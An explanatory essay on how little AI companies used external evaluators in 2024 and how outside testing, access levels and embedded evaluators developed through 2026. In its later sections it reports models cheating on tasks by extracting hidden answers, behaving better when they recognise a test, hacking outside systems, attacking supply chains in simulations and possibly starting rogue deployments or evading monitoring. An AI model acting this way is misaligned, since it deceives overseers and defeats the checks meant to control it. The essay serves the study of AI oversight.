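# Stein-Perlman's 2024 finding that AI companies barely used external evaluators, and outside testing since

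## What the May 2024 post found and how companies answered

External evaluation means that an organisation outside an AI company tests the company's models or reviews its safety practices. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also test those models themselves. An outside test adds a second measurement by people who do not profit from the release, and if the evaluator may publish the results, the public can use them to hold the company to account. By 2024 a handful of organisations did this work. In May of that year, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that companies were not routinely giving them new models before release, although many people who followed AI safety assumed they were. He could find only one recent case in public information, in which Google DeepMind had given a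 British government institute access, and he called that sharing minimal.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked what AI companies did to prevent extreme harm. A year after the post, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he described the site's rebuilt scorecard as mostly "a collection of information" and admitted he had doubts about its numbers. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

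He named three evaluators. METR, a US nonprofit called ARC Evals until December 2023, tests what AI models can do autonomously. Its co-founder Beth Barnes was leading its research when Filan interviewed her for *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). The UK AISI is the British government's testing body, which started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its stated mission is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. Apollo Research, based in London, looks mainly for deceptive behaviour in models.

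The post concerned dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or copying itself to new computers. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and METR (2024) wrote a procedure for it. The tester runs the model on practice tasks and sorts the failures into spurious and real ones. The tester fixes or patches over every spurious failure, such as a broken tool or the model's refusal to do a task it could do. For real failures, the tester tries further training or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The cycle repeats until the tester has dealt with every major type of failure, or has dealt with the top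 five causes and finds that new ones keep appearing. The tester uses the final set of tasks only after this, and a spurious failure at that stage may count as a success.

A tester who isn't allowed to train the model can do only part of this. Safeguards (the refusal training and filters that stop users from getting harmful output) can also hide an ability that a determined attacker would later uncover. So Stein-Perlman asked how much access a company gave testers, as well as whether it had shared a model at all.

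### The record, company by company

Stein-Perlman compared what each company had said about outside testing with what its published reports showed. In the table below, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4 are the companies' language models, and fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples.

| Company | What it had said | What the public record showed by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" in its risk assessment | Unnamed outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro before release, with safety training left in and no fine-tuning |
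| Anthropic | Its safety policy mentioned "external audits" among early thoughts on a future, more dangerous class of model | "Currently nothing"; it had shared Claude 2 with METR in the first half of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Qualified third parties would audit its scorecard of model risks; in February 2023 it had also called independent audits before release important | "Currently nothing"; it had shared GPT-4 with METR in the first half of 2023 |
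| Meta | It had joined the White House commitments on red-teaming | Outside experts had probed its models for help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Microsoft | It had joined the same commitments | It was still "building out external red-teaming capacity" |

Google DeepMind's record was the best of the five. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, outside groups had "black-box" access to a December 2023 checkpoint of Gemini Ultra for several weeks. They could send prompts and read answers through a chat window or a programming interface, but they never had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or the version from before safety training. The topics they tested included cyber-attacks and autonomous replication. Stein-Perlman wrote that the filters stayed on for this model, which is slightly too harsh, since groups using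 the programming interface could turn some of them down or off. Google still wanted most of the testing done with filters on, so that it would resemble what end users encounter. That is reasonable for a product test but a poor way to find out what the model could do for someone who gets past the filters.

The programme continued on much the same terms. In 2025, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), outside groups again had black-box access for some weeks. They tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the one that Google put on general release.

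For Anthropic and OpenAI, Stein-Perlman found no testing since early 2023, when METR had tested one model from each company. On 30 May 2024, six days after the post appeared, METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in which Barnes wrote that METR had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on them consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a release decision, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

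OpenAI had admitted this in GPT-4's system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, which METR's clarification quotes at length. The testers received several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and they never had access to the version that OpenAI released. The released version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions in the tests. OpenAI concluded that the testers would need to repeat the work on the final model, with their own fine-tuning, to reach a reliable judgment.

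Some of the confusion about METR's role came from earlier wording, including METR's own. In 2023, Barnes told a general audience in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* that ARC was partnering with leading companies "as a third-party evaluator". Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, a statement for the British government, listed the ARC evaluation among the "third-party test and evaluation schemes" the company had taken part in. Neither description is false, but a reader could easily infer an oversight arrangement that did not exist.

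### Red-teaming and the White House commitments

Most companies could answer that they did use outsiders, for external red-teaming. Stein-Perlman anticipated this reply and distinguished red-teaming from model evaluation. In red-teaming, as he described it, a company shares a model with several experts in a dangerous field, such as bioengineering, and each spends perhaps 10 hours on open-ended attempts to make the model misbehave. In a model evaluation, specialists in elicitation run partly automated, standardised tests that took them something like 10,000 hours to build.

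The thousandfold gap overstates the difference, because the first figure is time spent with the model and the second is preparation time. The methods also overlap in practice. Some of the outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro probed it by hand, while others built automatic tests and gave Google quantitative results. But the distinction still matters for the main argument. If an expert fails to get dangerous advice out of a model in 10 hours, that shows the advice is not easy to get, but it is weak evidence about what a well-resourced attacker could do in a month. The result is also hard to compare between models.

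The distinction also determines how much the American companies had promised. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) records the voluntary commitments that several of them made to the Biden administration in July 2023. They committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", drawing on "independent domain experts", for all major public releases of the models covered. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The red-teaming was to address the same subjects as dangerous-capability evaluations: biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, and the capacity of models to "self-replicate".

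An introductory paragraph in the same document describes a broader duty to subject systems to "external testing" and to publish the results of risk assessments. The numbered commitments are less general. They do not require a company to use a specialist evaluator, and they don't specify how long outsiders should have access to the model or whether its safeguards should be removed. A company that invited a few biologists to test its model for a day or two could fairly claim to have kept its commitment to outside testing in that field, which is why Stein-Perlman could report both that companies had done red-teaming and that they were hardly using external evaluators.

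### What companies had promised the British government

A separate dispute concerned the UK AISI. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that even then it was unclear exactly what the companies had pledged to share. In November Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" and would work together on testing new models before release. He also thanked the companies for agreeing to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

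In spring 2024 Politico reported that little had come of this. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with the UK AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute a chance to test it. Politico relied on four people close to the matter for its claim that OpenAI and Meta had given no access to their forthcoming models.

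Stein-Perlman did not dispute the facts about access, but he doubted that companies had promised it. He suspected that every claim of such a promise traced back to a single session at Bletchley, whose published outcome was "devoid of specific commitments". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, supports his reading. In it, governments recognise a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", participants agree that assessment should happen both before and after deployment, and developers accept a responsibility to conduct safety testing, but nothing obliges a company to give anyone else access to a model.

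British officials continued to describe a firmer agreement. The UK government's press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), announced that companies and countries had "agreed a ground-breaking plan". In February 2024 Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK AISI, wrote that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), an account of a Financial Times story. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that companies had signed up at the summit to testing before deployment.

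One of the newsletter's writers disagreed with Stein-Perlman, arguing that there had probably been a verbal agreement because the companies did not deny one when journalists asked. In that case, the writer argued, they had broken the spirit of a promise without breaching any written term. Stein-Perlman replied that the informal agreement was probably just the Bletchley session. The June 2023 announcement is some evidence against this, since it names three companies and predates the summit by months, but it did not specify access before release. Most likely, the companies let politicians announce a general willingness to cooperate and never settled which models the government would get, when, or with what safeguards removed. Stein-Perlman found it puzzling that the companies did not clear the matter up.

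### What the method could miss

Stein-Perlman relied on public statements, so he could not have distinguished a company that shared a model privately from one that shared nothing. There are signs that this was a real risk. Days before his post, Hogarth wrote in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute had tested one frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on such testing, with details to follow. The British government still keeps much of this private. When a member of parliament asked which companies had given the institute their newest models before release, the minister Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Even so, Politico used sources with inside knowledge and reached the same result for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so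 the public record was probably not missing much in spring 2024.

The first version of the post also left out the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was described in the model's public technical report. Stein-Perlman corrected this after Mary Phuong, a Google DeepMind researcher, pointed him to the report. The testing was more serious than he had assumed. Outside groups had "a number of weeks" with a February 2024 checkpoint and could turn the safety filters down or off. Google paid the groups, which came from universities, civil society and commercial firms. Some worked on the tests full time, and others worked one to three days a week. He apologised and revised the entry but kept his conclusion, because the groups still could not fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training.

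The post was about access. It barely covered how much time an evaluator needs, or how independent a tester is when the company under test selects it, pays it and checks in with it regularly, as Google did with these groups.

### Cost, capacity and willingness

Anthropic had offered one reason a company that believed in outside testing might not do more of it, writing that its work with METR had required "significant science and engineering support" from its own staff. Stein-Perlman could see why deep access might take a lot of work, but not why it should be hard to give an evaluator a login to the model about to be released, along with a version without filters or refusal training.

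Other evidence on how much work it takes to give evaluators access is mixed. Anthropic had written in an essay on evaluation that it took considerable engineering to install BIG-bench, a public collection of 204 tests by more than 450 contributors, on its own systems. But that work arises when a company runs somebody else's tests, and an evaluator with remote access runs its own. A commenter on the post, writing from METR's side and taking care not to breach a nondisclosure agreement, described more mundane problems with the 2023 work. The commenter said Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served its models while METR wanted them running constantly and at high volume, and both organisations, growing fast, kept changing their points of contact. Another comment said that once the arrangements exist, sharing a model is "a button you click", so long as the company trusts the evaluator not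 to leak. This suggests that giving access takes a lot of work the first time and little afterwards.

The risk of leaks is a better objection, and Stein-Perlman granted it. Anyone with early access may let slip a release date, a new feature or an embarrassing demonstration. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that both sides need secrecy. Developers need to protect their systems, and evaluators need to hide their test questions, because a test loses its value if the developer can see the questions in advance. The need for secrecy is a reason to design access carefully, but a less convincing reason to refuse it, since Google had managed to share two models with outside groups before release.

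Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Stein-Perlman thought the remark looked bad, but allowed that Clark might not have meant technical difficulty and that Politico might have removed context. Politico also reported that Anthropic was working with the UK AISI on how such tests could run. Gale, citing the Financial Times, wrote that companies wanted to know how long the British tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Meta's Nick Clegg complained that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction, and regarded the American institute as Meta's main partner.

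A commenter, phgubbins, relayed a more fundamental objection from an employee of one of the companies. Asked about plans for external evaluators, the employee said, as phgubbins recalled, roughly that they were "very slow" and that the company was "just far better at eliciting capabilities" from its own models. The employee and the company are anonymous and the wording is from memory, so this is weak evidence of what any company thought. The argument still deserves an answer, because a developer probably does know its own model best. Part of that advantage comes from access the developer could share, such as the ability to fine-tune. Greater skill also doesn't make a company accountable, because the public cannot tell from a company's own tests whether it looked hard for bad news.

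In late 2024, during an online discussion of Anthropic's revised safety policy, Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he knew of no third party able to perform a strong audit of the company, citing METR's own clarification. Third-party audit felt to him like "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition", he wrote, adding that Anthropic was funding new evaluators and had committed to seeking outside experts' comments on its reports. Stein-Perlman replied that Hatfield-Dodds had misread the clarification. In Stein-Perlman's view, METR had complained of nondisclosure terms and poor access, and Anthropic could change both by committing to share models before release and letting METR publish.

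A METR staff member then conceded part of Hatfield-Dodds's case. METR was short of people, could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading company's models at short notice, and did not want to discourage competitors by seeming to have the work covered. But the companies' willingness to share access and information was, the staff member wrote, "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise". A member of SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had written under the original post that his organisation wanted to test models before release but had to rely on each company to arrange it.

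METR had an interest in getting more access, and Anthropic in not looking reluctant. But the less demanding options METR offered favour its account. METR could comment on a company's draft safety policy or testing plan, go through a checklist of good practice, or place one employee inside the company to watch how it ran its own evaluations. None of these required the large team that Anthropic's employee thought was missing. METR also expected that if a full evaluation fell through because it lacked staff, both it and the company would want to make this public so that nobody blamed the company.

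## Testing a model before release: access, time and the right to publish

A pre-deployment evaluation begins when the company gives an outside evaluator access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. The evaluator normally uses it through a programming interface (API), while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company may also supply a version without refusal training, the text of the model's reasoning, and answers to questions about how it built and tested the model.

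In its first year, UK AISI worked towards a three-tier system of testing, described in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The first tier was automated question sets and tasks, which took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results suggested a jump in capability in a dangerous field, staff would spend a week or two on manual elicitation, finding new ways around the safeguards and some expert red-teaming. The most worrying cases would get several weeks of testing, possibly including a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

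The evaluator shares its findings with the company and writes a draft for publication. The company usually reviews the draft, and the final version appears on the evaluator's website, in the company's system card, or both.

### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, because a company can provide plenty of one and little of another. They describe three levels of access to the model. The most limited is black-box access, which Google gave its outside testers. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and some information about the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access adds full use of the activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt)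 and the gradients (which show how changes to those numbers would change the output).

From these they build three Access Levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a version without refusal training, the model's reasoning text and the ability to switch filters off | Outline of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, how well its safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
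| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Google's 2024 tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro would have fallen short of even AL1, because the outside groups never received a version without safety training. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, and they matched the levels to the standards in the European Union's Code of Practice. They worked from public information, so companies may have given some evaluators more access than was publicly reported. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights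 were secret.

More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a hidden trigger planted in a model is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data. An evaluator with only a few days can't make much use of a large set of internal documents.

### What a clean result is worth

Deeper access matters most when the evaluator finds nothing. Suppose 20% of models, or 200 in every 1,000, are dangerous, and testers never flag a safe one. If testers with deep access detect 90% of the dangerous models, they clear the other 20 along with the 800 safe ones. A model they clear still has a 20 in 820 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4%. If testers who have to work through safeguards detect only 40%, they clear 120 dangerous models, and the chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises to 120 in 920, or about 13%.

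In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before testing and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates. But the formula also shows why repeating a shallow test is a poor substitute for a deep one. Two independent clean results at a 40% detection rate would lower the chance to about 8%. In practice, the second test would not be independent, because the refusal training that hid an ability from one team would probably hide it from the next.

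None of this applies when testers do find something. If they get a model to show a dangerous ability with its safeguards on, they have proved that the model has it without needing deeper access.

### How long evaluators have had

Testing periods range from no time before release to more than 20 business days in the scheme that Charnock and colleagues propose. They write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with tests they already have, but usually can't design new tests or rerun those that failed. A longer period can delay a release, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version tested differs from the one the public gets.

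Companies and evaluators have disclosed the actual testing periods for some models. miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The figures for the last two models in the table come from METR (2026) and its later summary on Claude Opus 5.5.

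| Model | Date | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
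| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

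The table doesn't show steady progress, but it may not represent the industry, because it leaves out many models for which nobody disclosed a period. The three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 were barely enough for UK AISI's lightest tier of automated tests, and well short of the week or two that the institute allowed for checking and reporting them. Apollo Research also had early access to that model but declined to give a formal assessment, because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

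In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with o3. METR had longer with o3, so not every outside group was given so little time. But METR had a week or less with each of the two earlier OpenAI models in the table, which fits the newspaper's account better.

### The tests since May 2024

Within months of Stein-Perlman's post, the gap he had found at Anthropic and OpenAI began to close. In late 2024 UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes published their own reports within a month of each launch and cautioned that their testing time had been limited. They found o1 broadly comparable to similar models, except that it solved some cyber-security challenges the others could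 not.

METR returned to regular testing as well. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists one evaluation in partnership with a developer in 2023 and eleven between August 2024 and September 2026. All eleven concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and some were published months after the model's release. METR takes no payment for the work, though companies give it free use of their models.

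The early tests supported only modest conclusions. After its week with GPT-4.5, METR (2025) thought the model was unlikely to pose large risks, but mainly because of what it already knew about the abilities and limits of current models. It did not think its own tests, or the results OpenAI had shared, were enough by themselves to support that conclusion.

OpenAI gave METR GPT-5's reasoning text, which helps a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is holding back. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of that text helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and showed that it had cheated on many tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. METR concluded that neither GPT-5 nor modestly improved versions of it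 were likely to pose risks by automating AI research or by copying themselves and escaping control. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. The same condition applied in November 2025, when METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement.

By June 2026, external evaluators had better access to models but got less reliable measurements. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning text, a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire on risk. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate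 was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure, when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level of self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the model did not reach even the lower "High" level, which is a stronger claim than METR's published conclusion.

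The tests were also becoming too easy for Anthropic's models. In the same month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR has since relied more on what Anthropic tells it. Its main evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, supplemented by its own tests.

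METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 that September, using five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not set out to assess whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety thresholds or whether the model was well-behaved. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this.

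The UK AI Security Institute's latest cyber tests are the clearest contrast with the Gemini tests of 2024. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported testing three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The task was to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded without human help in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was defending the network and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

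Sol failed with its safeguards off, which is better evidence of a real limit than a low score from Gemini was in 2024, when safety training might have held that model back. UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026, after both of the successful models were public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had the results in time for its release decisions. The institute did have early access to one of the two models, GPT-6 Astra. Its September report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026), describes a separate test run before that model's release, with the filters against cyber misuse turned off.

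### Who approves the report

Unlike in 2023, METR now publishes its findings, but the companies keep a good deal of control. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR wrote that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

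Anthropic's terms for Opus 5.5 took a different form. METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR signed off on the final text, which Anthropic printed in its system card. METR could therefore refuse wording it disagreed with, but readers can't tell what Anthropic changed.

Publication can also lag behind the work. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. By then it had finished a broader assessment of Anthropic using much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its fuller view.

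### The companies' own reports

Outside tests cover a small part of what companies claim about their models. The public has to rely on the companies' own evaluation reports for the rest, and in June 2025 Stein-Perlman argued that these reports mostly do not support the conclusions the companies draw from them. He mainly objected that companies publish scores without explaining why the scores indicate safety or what result would change their minds. For example, OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of a set of biology tests, but did not explain why it still considered the model below its threshold for dangerous ability.

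Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests were not bringing out enough of what their own models could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude that had earlier scored 0.51 in METR's tests. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman said he had picked such examples because they were visible, and that a systematic comparison was impossible from public information. Even so, the examples count against an anonymous company employee's 2024 claim that companies are far better than outsiders at bringing out what their models can do.

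Sometimes a company published its testing report only after releasing the model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety testing at the same time. Google's technical report later confirmed that it had used outside testers for that model, but the signatories complained that nobody outside the company could know this when the model came out.

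Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered. He did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' decisions about training or release, and he said dangerous-capability evaluations might turn out not to be very important. If he is right, the public would learn more if outsiders had better access, but the models might not be any safer.

### Models that recognise a test

A newer problem for both internal and external testers is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and some then behave better. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, argues that black-box tests for deception are losing their value for this reason.

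The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edited the model's reasoning, which an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot do. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed the passages of o3's reasoning that suggested it might be in a test. The rate of covert actions, meaning actions hidden from the model's users or overseers, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

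A model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning is not enough. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. That result is hard to interpret, because Sol may have been worse at recognising tests or may have recognised them without saying so.

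Apollo therefore asked for, at a minimum, access to reasoning text, fine-tuning, activations and versions with fewer safeguards. It also proposed a parity rule, under which outside testers would get access equivalent to what a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the outside testers don't need it. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from such a rule, but much of its evidence comes from the companies' own experiments.

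The main objection is security. Charnock and colleagues accept that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that access to activations and gradients could in principle help someone reconstruct parts of the model. They answer that evaluators can run these methods through a restricted API or on the company's premises, so the weights never leave the company's servers. That seems reasonable for a small number of vetted evaluators, though some tools for protecting both sides' secrets are still too slow or awkward for large models.

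White-box access would not answer every question about a model's safety. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. It said it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, because checking it requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

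## Evaluators working inside companies: access, redaction and independence

Even a thorough test of a finished model comes too late for some dangers. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Whether it succeeded would depend partly on the company, for example on whether it monitored the model everywhere it ran and how staff responded to warnings. Outsiders who can only prompt the final checkpoint learn almost nothing about this.

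Apollo's main example was a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argued that the problem arose much earlier in development than the checkpoint outside testers normally receive, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. It called for embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Apollo was preparing to offer this service itself, but its point about timing applies regardless of who does the evaluation.

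### A pilot with four companies

METR had already tried assessing companies as well as models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the AI agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not the means to make them highly robust.

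METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The four companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but none of them could veto the public report. This was an advance on 2023, when METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

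The companies still had two ways to keep unfavorable information out of the report. They could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw at any point before it approved non-public information for release, and METR would not announce the withdrawal, so a company could apparently read METR's private report about it and then drop out.

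METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies affected its work. It rarely pushed back on redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Going by that description, readers probably lost little of importance. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which may have been a greater loss to readers. Stein-Perlman's 2024 post was useful largely because it went company by company, whereas an industry-wide report makes it hard to tell which developer is being careless.

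### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

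OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

These pledges are easier to test than the ones British politicians announced in 2023, because the chief executives made them in their own names and specified "employee-like" access. That standard is still loose, since a company's employees do not all have the same access.

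On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed a stricter version in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as a senior employee doing a comparable risk assessment, including to data, tools and offices. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed, as did staff of METR, Transluce and other organisations that would do the evaluating. These evaluators stood to gain from better access, but some conditions, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, would also constrain them.

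### What METR got from Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead show this information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and their reasoned conclusions.

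Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access was close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic could not veto publication, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic did keep a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's publication.

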